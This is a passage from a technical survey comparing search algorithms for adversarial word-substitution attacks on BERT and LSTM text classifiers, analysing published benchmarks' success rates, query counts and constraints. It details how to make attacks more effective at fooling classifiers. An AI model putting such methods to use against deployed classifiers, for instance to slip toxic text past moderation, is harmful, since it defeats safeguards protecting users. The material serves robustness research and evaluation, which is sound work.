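The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate under both sets of constraints, contrary to what the original comparison had suggested. But changing the algorithm moved the success rate by only 1.4 or 3.9 points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80. If we compared TextFooler's ranking under its own constraints with the genetic algorithm under the strict ones, TextFooler's ranking would appear to be 79 points better, even though it is the worse algorithm.

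The 1.4-point difference is about one standard error if we treat the runs as independent samples of 1,000, so it could easily be chance. The 3.9-point difference is more than three standard errors, but it is smaller than the 4.5-point gap between the two figures for TextFooler's original settings on MR, 86.6% in the first experiment and 91.1% in the second. The lower figure matches the rate calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so the two figures probably come from different implementations.

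Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's higher published success rate came from lenient constraints, not a better search. Their experiment supports this, but it used neither the genetic attack's own constraints nor the original victim models. We therefore can't use it to determine how much of the 25.8-point gap on SNLI came from the constraints rather than the goal or the victim.

For the same reason, TextAttack's *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises against comparing ready-made attacks directly, since this ranks complete attacks rather than their search algorithms.

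### Comparisons within a shared search space

Some early papers did keep the candidates fixed. Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with a greedy baseline that applied the same Perturb step repeatedly to a single text. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews, compared with 52% for the baseline. This is good evidence that the population helped, but the baseline was weak because Perturb picks the word to change at random.

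Ren and colleagues gave PWWS and all its baselines candidates from WordNet. One baseline chose synonyms in the same way as PWWS but replaced words in text order. Against a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, this baseline lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 3.6%, and PWWS lowered it to 2.0%. The order mattered more on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset with ten topics, where a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.2% with text order and to 57.7% with PWWS. Ordering by saliency alone gave 66.7%, so most of PWWS's gain over text order came from also considering the effect of the best synonym. PWWS can also replace named entities, such as places, with others of the same type, but the description of the baselines mentions only WordNet, so the candidates may not have been quite identical. Ren and colleagues did not include a genetic algorithm.

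Zang and colleagues tested every combination of three candidate sources and three search algorithms on three datasets and two victim models. Their greedy algorithm was PWWS. The table gives the success rates against BERT, first on SST-2 and then on SNLI.

| Candidate source | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and language model | 56.2% / 42.4% | 66.2% / 44.3% | 74.4% / 53.1% |
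| WordNet | 64.6% / 52.7% | 78.4% / 56.0% | 80.9% / 62.6% |
| HowNet | 74.8% / 66.3% | unclear | 91.2% / 78.9% |

In all six columns, the published figures for the genetic algorithm with HowNet are identical to those for the particle swarm with word vectors. The two combinations have different perturbation rates elsewhere in the paper, so this is probably a copying error.

The particle swarm beat greedy search in all 18 comparisons, by 3 to 31 points, and beat the genetic algorithm in all 12 usable ones. The choice of algorithm clearly mattered more here than in Morris and colleagues' experiment, but the source of candidate words mattered too. On SNLI, greedy search with HowNet succeeded more often than the particle swarm with word vectors (66.3% against 53.1%), even though the swarm did better when both used the same source.

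The crossed design also lets us separate how much of an attack's advantage comes from its algorithm and how much from its candidates. On SST-2, the particle swarm with HowNet candidates beat the genetic attack with its original candidates by 25 points. Changing only the algorithm raised the success rate from 66.2% to 74.4%, and then switching to the HowNet candidates raised it to 91.2%, so about two thirds of the advantage came from the candidates.

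Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's own filters, taking 20 neighbours instead of 8, doubling the allowed distance and keeping 10 words instead of 4. The attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful examples that kept their true label, according to human judges, fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives valid successes on about 49% of inputs before the change and 47% after. The same calculation for the LSTM gives a rise from 44% to 54%, so looser filters can produce some real successes along with the invalid ones.

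Even this experiment was a limited comparison of the algorithms. It included neither beam search nor plain greedy search, and Zang and colleagues left out TextFooler because PWWS did better in almost all their tests. Algorithms that share candidate words can also still have different search spaces. Yoo and colleagues point out that the original code for both population methods did not check the constraints after combining texts, so a word that had passed the language model check in one context could end up in another.

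Zang and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm with the same population size and number of generations, but a generation of the swarm can use many times more queries than one of the genetic algorithm. Some of the swarm's advantage may come from the extra queries.

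## The 2020 benchmark with the search space held fixed

Yoo and colleagues ran ten versions of the main algorithms in the same search spaces and kept the two population methods within the constraints throughout. Their results appeared in November 2020, and TextAttack's documentation still refers readers to them.

### Set-up

The three search spaces described earlier take candidates from counter-fitted word vectors, HowNet and WordNet, and require a minimum of 0.9 on every similarity measure. No algorithm may change a stop word.

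Yoo and colleagues attacked two victim models, BERT-base and an LSTM, on Yelp and MR, but they report SNLI results only for BERT. These five pairs of model and dataset, each tested in three search spaces, make 15 settings. They used 1,000 inputs for Yelp and SNLI and 500 for MR, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points on MR is one input.

Both population methods kept the settings from their original papers, with a population of 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. In the genetic algorithm, the code now checks each child against the constraints after crossover. If the child fails, the code repeats the crossover up to 20 times, and if every attempt fails, it uses a randomly chosen parent instead. The particle swarm's moves must also satisfy the constraints. Without these checks, the population methods could have succeeded with texts that greedy search could not use.

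The main experiment had no query budget. The query figures are averages over successful attacks only, so they are lower than the number of queries an attacker would really use. In the word-vector space on Yelp, every algorithm failed against BERT on more than half the reviews, and a failed attack runs until the algorithm has nothing left to try or reaches its last round. The averages also cover different texts for different algorithms, because an algorithm that succeeds on more of the difficult texts has them included in its average.

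### Success rates and queries

Against BERT on Yelp, the success rates and average queries per success were as follows.

| Algorithm | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2%, 55 | 77.6%, 189 | 53.7%, 94 |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 |
| PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 |
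| Greedy search | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 42.0%, 2,857 | 95.0%, 10,766 | 65.9%, 5,033 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

On the much shorter MR sentences, all the algorithms needed fewer queries.

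| Algorithm | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 17.6%, 12 | 48.8%, 49 | 53.4%, 24 |
| Gradient ranking | 19.8%, 14 | 56.6%, 46 | 53.4%, 24 |
| Deletion ranking | 17.0%, 29 | 53.6%, 59 | 54.0%, 40 |
| PWWS | 21.0%, 41 | 73.6%, 205 | 58.2%, 71 |
| Greedy search | 20.6%, 35 | 78.6%, 214 | 59.4%, 69 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8%, 516 | 80.0%, 1,670 | 65.6%, 1,063 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 21.4%, 95 | 80.6%, 392 | 64.6%, 170 |
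| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 81.2%, 632 | 65.8%, 303 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8%, 2,413 | 82.4%, 2,039 | 65.4%, 2,078 |

The tables omit UNK, the ranking that replaces each word with an unknown token, because its success rate was within 1.6 points of deletion ranking's in all 15 settings.

In the word-vector space on Yelp, success rates range from 29.9% to 47.2% depending on the search algorithm, a difference of 17 points. Switching greedy search from word vectors to HowNet raises its success rate from 39.5% to 93.2%, or by 54 points. The same switch adds 45 to 68 points for the other pairs of victim and dataset.

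Some of those extra successes are probably not valid, since HowNet swaps such as "cheese" for "pie" can change the correct label on SNLI. Greedy search succeeded on 19.8% of SNLI inputs with word vectors and 87.3% with HowNet. Yoo and colleagues did not have human judges check how many of the changed texts kept their original label.

We can also check the formulas for query counts against these figures. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) gives average lengths of 157 words for Yelp reviews and 20 for MR sentences, so the reviews are roughly eight times as long. In the word-vector space, deletion ranking used 6.5 times as many queries on Yelp as on MR, and greedy search used 23 times as many. Yoo and colleagues plotted queries against text length and found linear growth for the ranking methods and quadratic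 growth for greedy and beam search, as the formulas predict.

The genetic algorithm's average also rose, from 516 queries on MR to 5,098 on Yelp, even though its formula does not depend on length. The longer reviews probably took more generations.

### Beam search, the particle swarm and the genetic algorithm

In every setting, either beam search of width 8 or the particle swarm had the highest success rate, sometimes tied with another algorithm. The swarm's success rate was on average 1.2 points higher than beam search's, but the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries.

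The second figure leaves out one extreme setting. Against BERT on SNLI with word vectors, both algorithms succeeded on 20.1% of inputs, but beam search averaged 18 queries and the swarm 1,248. Including this setting raises the average ratio from 6.3 to 10.8. Greedy search needed seven queries per success there, so a typical input had only a handful of valid replacements. Many of the swarm's queries were probably for texts it had already tried. The median ratio over all 15 settings, about 3.7, better reflects the usual difference in the number of queries.

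The average gain of 1.2 points is misleading too, because nearly all of it comes from Yelp. In the six Yelp settings, the swarm beat beam search by an average of 2.8 points, and its largest lead was 7.6 points, against BERT with WordNet. In the nine settings with shorter texts, its average lead was 0.1 points, and it did slightly worse than beam search in three of them. The swarm's extra queries would therefore gain an attacker almost nothing on single sentences, but they might be worthwhile on long reviews when few synonyms are available.

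The swarm may do better on long texts because it keeps 60 texts instead of eight and can restore original words. It also made more queries, 2.5 to 4 times as many as beam search on Yelp. A beam three times as wide would have made about as many. Yoo and colleagues tested no beam wider than eight, so we can't tell whether a wider one would have matched the swarm.

Compared with greedy search, a beam width of 4 raised the success rate by an average of 1.6 points, and a width of 8 by 2.1 points. A width of 8 used from 1.6 times as many queries as greedy search, on SNLI with HowNet, to 6.8 times as many, on Yelp with word vectors. The increase is small on SNLI because many attacks there succeed in the first round, which uses the same number of queries at any width.

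The genetic algorithm did worse than its original comparison with a weak baseline had suggested. It beat beam search with a width of 8 in only one of the 15 settings, the LSTM on MR with word vectors, where its success rate was 39.0% against 38.6%, a difference of two inputs out of 500. It tied in two settings and lost in 12, and it used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues conclude that it generally has a lower success rate and uses more queries than the simpler beam search.

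Plain greedy search is a closer match for the genetic algorithm. On MR and SNLI, the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in all nine settings, by up to 6.2 points. On Yelp, greedy search had the higher rate in five of the six settings, and the genetic algorithm used about three to eight times as many queries. In a long review, most of the words the genetic algorithm picks at random will hardly affect the label, whereas greedy search checks every word before choosing.

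The benchmark also suggests that extra queries explain part of the swarm's lead over the genetic algorithm in Zang and colleagues' experiments. On Yelp, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm by up to 12.8 points while using 2.4 to 5.7 times as many queries. On the shorter texts, the difference was never more than 2.4 points, and the genetic algorithm did slightly better twice. With HowNet candidates, though, the swarm used fewer queries per success than the genetic algorithm against BERT on SNLI (398 vs. 477) and against the LSTM on MR (795 vs. 949).

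### Word importance rankings

Deletion ranking had a higher success rate than random order in 14 of the 15 settings. The exception was BERT on MR with word vectors, where random order succeeded on three more inputs. The median lead was only 1.7 points. The large gains were mainly with HowNet candidates, where deletion ranking raised the success rate by 19.6 points against BERT on Yelp and by 12.2 points against the LSTM on MR.

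The published pseudocode for importance ranking ends the search at the first word that has no valid replacement. On SNLI with word vectors, few words have a valid replacement, yet random order came within two points of greedy search. That result would be very unlikely if the search ended so early, so the code used in the experiments must have skipped such words.

The whole-text constraints are a likely reason that order affects the success rate even when the attack eventually reaches every word in the list. In the HowNet space, the changed text must keep a BERTScore of at least 0.9 with the original, so each replacement leaves less room for later ones. In a 20-word sentence, a few useless early replacements can rule out the one that would have changed the label. A long review can take more replacements before it reaches the limit.

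The results for PWWS, which differs from UNK only in the order in which it replaces words, fit this explanation. Against BERT with HowNet candidates, the success rate rose from 53.6% with UNK to 73.6% with PWWS on MR, but only from 92.3% to 95.1% on Yelp.

Yoo and colleagues are nevertheless sceptical of PWWS. It used more queries than greedy search in eight of the 15 settings and had a higher success rate in only two. They put greedy search's average advantage at 2.5%, but the success rates in their table give 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.5% may be a relative difference.

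This verdict is fair for short texts but too harsh for long ones. All eight settings in which PWWS used more queries than greedy search are on MR or SNLI. On Yelp it used less than half as many in every setting, and its success rate was about two to three points higher than UNK's. Against BERT with HowNet candidates, it succeeded more often than greedy search (95.1% against 93.2%) with about a third of the queries. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which PWWS saves queries only when the attack needs several replacements.

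Gradient ranking has low query counts in the tables, but it requires access to the victim model's gradients and doesn't always rank words well. Yoo and colleagues count 12 settings in which the UNK and deletion rankings matched or beat gradient ranking. On SNLI with HowNet candidates, gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4% of inputs, 14 percentage points below random order.

### How much the algorithm matters

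Yoo and colleagues write that the choice of search algorithm can have a "modest impact" on attack success rate. One way to test this is to compare deletion ranking, a common method that needs few queries, with the best algorithm in the same setting. The table shows how many percentage points of success rate an attacker loses by using deletion ranking.

| Victim and dataset | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
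|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 13.5 | 4.7 | 20.6 |
| BERT, MR | 4.8 | 28.8 | 11.8 |
| BERT, SNLI | 1.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 5.8 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| LSTM, MR | 2.8 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The median difference is 5.8 points, which can reasonably be called modest, but the differences range from 1.6 to 28.8 points, and the largest are big enough to change the conclusion of a robustness test. Against BERT on MR with HowNet candidates, deletion ranking breaks 53.6% of the inputs and the particle swarm breaks 82.4%. A researcher who used only deletion ranking would report that the model withstood the attack on 232 of 500 sentences, but it withstands the particle swarm on only 88.

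In that setting the algorithm matters almost as much as the search space. Switching deletion ranking from word vectors to HowNet raises its success rate on MR by 36.6 points, and then replacing deletion ranking with the swarm adds 28.8. For random order, the switch to HowNet adds 31.2 points, and then replacing random order with the swarm adds 33.6.

Greedy search recovers 25 of the 28.8 points lost, reaching 78.6% in the same setting with 214 queries, about a tenth of what the swarm uses. Beam search with a width of 4 reaches 80.6% with 392 queries. Results on MR therefore depend more on whether the search ranks the words once or re-examines them after each replacement than on how complicated the search is.

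A better algorithm can help only if the search space contains successful texts that a simpler one misses. On SNLI with word vectors, both beam widths and the swarm succeeded on 20.1% of inputs, and the genetic algorithm on 20.0%. These searches probably found nearly every input that could be broken, and random order found most of them, with a success rate of 18.3%. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) also pointed to the shortage of candidates under strict constraints.

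At the other extreme, almost any algorithm succeeds. On Yelp, HowNet substitutions fooled the LSTM in 88.3% of cases even with random order, so the swarm could add at most 11.7 points, and it added 10.5. The algorithm had the largest effect between these extremes, where many inputs could be broken but the right combination of words was hard to find. The LSTM was easier to attack than BERT in all six comparisons on the same data and search space, and deletion ranking fell less far behind on the LSTM.

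### Quality of the changed texts

An algorithm with a high success rate may produce worse adversarial examples, such as ones that change more words than necessary. Yoo and colleagues compared the examples on three measures: the perturbation rate, the similarity between the Universal Sentence Encoder's vectors for the original and altered texts, and the rise in perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a large rise suggests awkward wording. To compare the algorithms on the same inputs, they used only those that every algorithm had attacked successfully.

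The results for BERT on Yelp with word vectors are typical of the long reviews.

| Algorithm | Words changed | Similarity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 3.20% | 0.950 | 20.1% |
| Greedy search | 3.41% | 0.948 | 21.5% |
| PWWS | 4.36% | 0.942 | 27.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 5.06% | 0.936 | 33.9% |
| Particle swarm | 6.61% | 0.929 | 47.3% |
| Deletion ranking | 6.85% | 0.928 | 47.2% |
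| Random order | 8.18% | 0.920 | 59.1% |

In a review of 157 words, these rates come to about five changed words for beam search and ten for the particle swarm. Beam search had the lowest perturbation rate in every setting, although greedy search was usually close and sometimes tied. Beam search adds one replacement per round and stops after the first successful round, so it tries texts with few changes before texts with many. The particle swarm can copy several words in one move and stops when any particle succeeds, however many words that particle has changed.

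The swarm's higher success rate on Yelp comes with larger changes to the text as well as more queries. In attacks on BERT with HowNet candidates, it changed 6.08% of the words and raised perplexity by 62.3%, compared with 2.42% and 21.4% for beam search. On SNLI the differences almost disappear, because most successful attacks change only one or two words regardless of the algorithm. With word vectors, beam search changed 5.59% of the words and the swarm 5.76%.

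Searches that changed fewer words usually had higher similarity and a smaller rise in perplexity, but not always. On SNLI with WordNet candidates, PWWS changed more words than beam search (6.59% against 6.50%) but had slightly higher similarity and a smaller rise in perplexity.

Inputs that every algorithm can break are the easy ones, since even random order and the weakest ranking succeeded on them. For BERT with word vectors, that is at most 299 of the 1,000 Yelp reviews and at most 85 of the 500 MR sentences. The comparison leaves out the reviews that only the particle swarm could break, which may have needed many more replacements.

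The WordNet results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The WordNet search space requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.9, yet the successful MR texts had an average similarity between 0.827 and 0.866 against BERT. An average can't be lower than the minimum if both use the same measure on the same texts. The code may have compared only part of each text, or compared it with the previous step instead of the original. If the check rarely rejected anything on MR, this would also help explain why the order in which the search changed words mattered so little there, with success rates of 53.4% for random order and 54.0% for deletion ranking.

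Beam search can also supply several successful texts to choose from. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that searches until it finds a set number of them. It then uses BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, to select the one closest to the original. The attack combines beam search with importance ranking and can also delete words, so its results don't isolate the effect of the search.

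### Recommendations by input length

Yoo and colleagues base their advice mainly on the length of the text. For a sentence or two they recommend beam search, which has a high success rate and uses a manageable number of queries on short inputs. For anything longer than a few sentences they consider word importance ranking the most practical choice. If only the success rate matters, they recommend beam search or the particle swarm even for long texts.

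The advice for short texts holds up well. Against BERT on MR with WordNet candidates, beam search with a width of 8 succeeded on 65.8% of inputs with 303 queries, while deletion ranking succeeded on 54.0% with 40. Three hundred queries is few for a researcher who runs the victim model locally. Someone who has to pay for each query or avoid detection might still prefer the ranking, and the ranking methods also did better at small query budgets on Yelp and MR in separate tests by Yoo and colleagues.

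For long texts, the choice of algorithm also depends on the search space. With HowNet candidates on Yelp, deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of reviews against BERT with 364 queries, so an algorithm that uses more queries could improve on it only slightly. With WordNet candidates, deletion ranking succeeded on only 54.3%, while greedy search reached 63.2% and particle swarm optimization 74.9%. Researchers who want a higher success rate than deletion ranking on long texts, but don't have enough queries for greedy search, could use PWWS, despite Yoo and colleagues' doubts about it.

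The choice of search also depends on the purpose of the attack. Yoo and colleagues point out that adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a model more robust, needs those examples quickly. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 successful examples from Yelp with HowNet candidates and can run a thousand queries a second. Excluding queries spent on failed attacks, deletion ranking would take about an hour and the particle swarm about a week. For a robustness evaluation on a few hundred texts, the extra computing time is less of a problem, and a weak search can make the model look safer than it is.

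### Limits and newer evidence

The benchmark controls the search space well, but its figures date from 2020. BERT-base and the LSTM were already familiar then, and much larger language models now do many of the same classification tasks. As of March 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no new code in the benchmark's repository since October 2020. There appears to be no rerun of the full comparison on classifiers from 2025 or 2026.

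All three datasets are in English, and two are sentiment tasks. In a language with more varied word endings, for example, a part-of-speech check could be less effective, because a substitute of the right word class might still have the wrong form. The results also don't show how the algorithms would compare under much looser constraints, which leave more texts to search.

Yoo and colleagues used one population size and one number of rounds for the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm. A smaller swarm might have succeeded nearly as often on short texts with far fewer queries, and more rounds might have helped the genetic algorithm on long ones. The published tables give a single success rate for each setting, with no measure of variation over repeated runs. The genetic algorithm, the particle swarm and random order all depend on chance, so differences of a few inputs, including the genetic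 algorithm's only win over beam search, could disappear on a second run.

Some later studies cover parts of the same question. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT and DistilBERT abusive-language classifiers to make them label toxic text as benign. They tried beam search and a genetic algorithm, but recommend the UNK ranking for most uses. Their recommended attack combines near-synonyms with misspellings and changes at most 10% of the words, so its search space differs from any in the benchmark. The victim models are from the same generation as BERT-base.

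Belde and colleagues tested newer victims, including DeBERTa and Llama 3. They took all replacements from WordNet and varied only how the attack selects the next word to change. On IMDB reviews, the standard method of deleting one word at a time succeeded on 98% of inputs against Llama 3 with an average of 430 queries, and on 70% against DeBERTa with 303. A newer or larger model is therefore not necessarily harder to attack this way. For each of these two models, all the selection methods had success rates within three percentage points of one another, but their query counts differed more. The study didn't include beam search, the genetic algorithm or the particle swarm, so it can't show whether the benchmark's ranking of them still holds.

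Researchers still publish comparisons that change the search space along with the algorithm. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, compared a new genetic attack, GAversary, with two earlier attacks, BAE and A2T. In the best case, GAversary lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6%. But GAversary chooses its substitutes differently from BAE and places no constraint on part of speech or similarity in meaning. It also changed nearly twice as many words. The lower accuracy could come from the genetic search, the looser rules, or both.

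## Random and query-free substitution as baselines

The random order in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark affects only which word the attacker tries next. The attacker still queries the victim model with every candidate for that word and keeps the best one. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) went further in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, testing attacks that pick the replacement without querying the victim model.

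They attacked the benchmark's BERT classifiers on MR and SNLI, using candidates from counter-fitted word vectors. They ran the methods both with the benchmark's constraints for that search space and with no constraints. Their code, StatNLP's *DiscreteZoo*, is a modified copy of TextAttack and the benchmark's repository, so their results are easy to compare with the benchmark's.

### DiscreteZOO

Berger and colleagues also built a more elaborate method, DiscreteZOO, which estimates a gradient from the victim model's scores. It adapts an attack on image classifiers from Chen (2017), in *ZOO*. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimization, which means optimization that uses only a function's values and not its derivatives. For an image, the attacker can make one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compare the two outputs. If f is the output and h the size of the change, the slope for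 that pixel is roughly

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h.

An attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, because most points between two word vectors don't correspond to any word. DiscreteZOO therefore replaces the word with some of its actual neighbours and queries the model with each resulting text. Each query measures how much the score changes when the vector moves a known distance in a known direction. The method uses these changes to estimate the direction in which the score rises fastest, then uses that estimate to choose a replacement.

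In a made-up example with two-dimensional vectors, neighbour A lies at (0.2, 0) from the original word and raises the score by 0.10, a slope of 0.5 along the first axis. Neighbour B lies at (0, 0.2) and lowers the score by 0.02, a slope of −0.1 along the second. These slopes give an estimated rise of 0.5 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.11 for neighbour C, at (0.2, −0.1), and an estimated fall of 0.07 for neighbour D, at (−0.1, 0.2). The attacker would try C next and could skip D.

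The estimate is much rougher in practice because real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and a few neighbours give slopes in only a few of them. As with gradient ranking, the size of the move from one word to another adds more error.

The gradient estimates did not improve on the existing search algorithms when constraints were applied, but they helped slightly without constraints, where each word has many more candidates.

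### Choosing a replacement without queries

Three simple rules need no scores. The attacker replaces a word with a random, the closest, or the farthest neighbour among the available candidates. The closest neighbour is the most likely to preserve the word's meaning, while the farthest makes the biggest change to the vector the victim model receives.

These rules choose the replacement without queries, but the attacker still has to send the changed text to the victim model to find out whether the label has changed. Each replacement therefore takes one query instead of T. Replacing all 20 words in the earlier example takes at most 20 queries, compared with 100 if the attacker tries five candidates for every word. These counts exclude any queries used to order the words.

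The fourth baseline makes random substitutions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and checks the predicted label after each until the label changes. It never compares scores, so an attacker who sees only the predicted class could also use it.

### Results on MR

The table compares greedy search with repeated random sampling on MR. The middle row comes from an additional experiment in which Berger and colleagues lowered the similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7.

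| Constraints | Greedy search | Repeated random sampling | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 0.9 | 20.6%, 35 queries | 17.3%, 15 queries | 3.3 points |
| Thresholds of 0.7 | 84.6% | 63.9% | 20.7 points |
| None | 100%, 1,112 queries | 98.7%, 16 queries | 1.3 points |

Under the benchmark's constraints, random sampling achieved 84% of greedy search's success rate with less than half the queries. Berger and colleagues do not say whether their query averages include failed attacks, but their figures for greedy search are identical to the benchmark's, which exclude failures. Without constraints, random sampling used about a seventieth of the queries, and almost no attacks failed, so including failures would make little difference to the averages.

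Random sampling also did far more damage to the text. Without constraints, it changed 37.5% of the words, while greedy search changed 9.2%. In a 20-word sentence, that is seven or eight words compared with about two. Greedy search uses much of its larger query budget to keep the number of changes low. On MR, it had so many candidates to examine that replacing two words took more than a thousand queries, but two replacements were usually enough for the attack to succeed.

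### Why there is so little to search

At a minimum cosine of 0.9, a word has 0.72 neighbours on average. The average is 2.63 among words with at least one neighbour, so about 27% of words (0.72/2.63) have a neighbour at all.

In a 20-word MR sentence with typical words, five or six words can change, with about 14 single-word replacements in total. Combining these gives roughly 3.63^5.5, or about 1,200, changed texts, compared with 3.7 × 10^15 in the earlier example, which had five candidates for each of 20 words. The part-of-speech and BERTScore checks then remove some of the 1,200.

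In a search space this small, a clever choice of replacement can't gain much. When a word has one neighbour, the random, closest and farthest rules all pick it. Across all words with neighbours, a random pick is the best one at least 38% of the time (1/2.63). Estimating a gradient makes even less sense, because an attacker with two or three candidates can try them all with the same number of queries as the estimate would take.

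The benchmark's own random ordering supports this explanation. It queried every candidate and kept the best, yet its success rate on MR was 17.6%, almost the same as the 17.3% for repeated random sampling.

The result without constraints has a different cause. Every word has many candidates, including words with different meanings, and the attacker may change as many words as needed. Enough of the possible texts change the label that a random sequence of substitutions soon produces one.

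Between these two extremes, the search algorithm makes a large difference. With thresholds of 0.7, greedy search beat random sampling by more than 20 points on the same dataset. The 2020 benchmark showed the same pattern.

### Differences in the rules

TextAttack's RepeatModification constraint prevents an attack from changing the same word twice. Berger and colleagues had to drop it for repeated random sampling, which can return to the same word many times, but kept it for the other methods.

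When it does, it draws from the neighbours of the current word, not those of the original, so the text can drift. Two steps that each have a cosine of 0.9 can end at a word whose cosine with the original is only 0.62, and three steps can lower it to 0.22. Comparing each new word with the original prevents this, but the runs without constraints had no such check.

Random sampling and greedy search therefore had slightly different search spaces, even in the constrained runs. The advantage was probably small at 0.9, where most words have no allowed substitutes. It could matter more at looser thresholds, though greedy search won easily there anyway.

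### Are the tasks too easy and the constraints too strict?

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box text attacks. The tasks are too easy in the runs without constraints, where nearly any method finds a successful text, and the constraints are too strict in the runs at 0.9, where few inputs have one.

The second half of this conclusion depends on what counts as a success. With no constraints, nothing ensures that the altered text still has its original label. Morris and colleagues show that this can be a problem even under TextFooler's loose constraints. In a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's answer changed from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence. Positive is a reasonable reading of the new sentence, but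 the attack counted the change as a success. A method that replaces seven or eight words in a sentence with no check on meaning is likely to produce many more such cases. The 98.7% therefore shows how easily random substitutions change BERT's output, but it is weak evidence of how often that output is wrong.

Human judgements suggest that the problem is common even in published attacks. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) describes a survey of 378 adults who judged the sentiment of original texts and texts altered by nine word-based attacks. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals but only 71.9% of the altered texts.

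A threshold as high as 0.9 is also well justified. Morris and colleagues based it on human judgements of word pairs. With this threshold and their other stricter checks, the average rating for preserved meaning on MR rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5. A low success rate under such rules may accurately measure how well BERT withstands synonym substitution.

Lowering the threshold would mostly add unsuitable words to the search space. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles, using the same counter-fitted vectors. On average, 1.2 of the 30 were synonyms according to WordNet, and only 0.2 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 1.6 were different forms of the same word. The remaining 27 were mostly unrelated words. WordNet misses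 some acceptable substitutes, so more neighbours are probably usable, but the number would have to be many times higher for most of the list to be valid.

Chiang and Lee also found that different forms of a word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", tend to have a higher cosine similarity than true synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore removes some good synonyms but keeps these changes of ending, which are often ungrammatical. On this evidence, cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether a substitution is valid, and no single threshold will give a search space that is both large and free of invalid substitutions.

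WordNet and HowNet supply more candidates, and in the 2020 benchmark, the differences between algorithms on MR were larger with them. But a dictionary does not guarantee valid substitutions either. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made with WordNet synonyms and found that 75.4% belonged to a different sense of the word. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" but also "urge", which belongs to a different sense.

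Berger and colleagues are right that MR with word vectors at 0.9 is a poor test of search algorithms, but their broader claim about the benchmark goes too far. They tested one of its three search spaces, on its two datasets of short texts, and their own results at 0.7 show that search can matter a lot on one of those datasets.

### What a random baseline adds

An attack's success rate depends on both the search algorithm and how easy the search space is to attack. A random baseline estimates the search space's contribution. On MR at 0.9, random substitutions reach 17.3% and greedy search reaches 20.6%, so greedy search adds only 3.3 percentage points.

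The arithmetic is simplest when each attempt is independent. If a share q of the valid texts fools the victim model, then n random draws find at least one such text with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, 35 random queries succeed 30% of the time and 300 succeed 95% of the time, so an algorithm that uses 300 queries on such an input and succeeds 95% of the time is no better than random sampling. If q is one in a million, 300 random queries will almost always fail, and an algorithm that succeeds is clearly using the scores well. The formula assumes independent draws, so it doesn't exactly describe Berger and colleagues' baseline, which samples repeatedly on an already altered text. It still shows why a random baseline should have as many queries as the algorithm it is compared with.

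The baseline should also have the same limit on changed words. Greedy search without constraints changed about two words per sentence and used 1,112 queries. If a fraction q of two-word changes fool the model, a random search restricted to such changes needs 1/q queries on average, so it would be as efficient only if q were at least about 1/1,100. The published comparison doesn't show whether q is that high, because random sampling had no limit on the number of words it could change.

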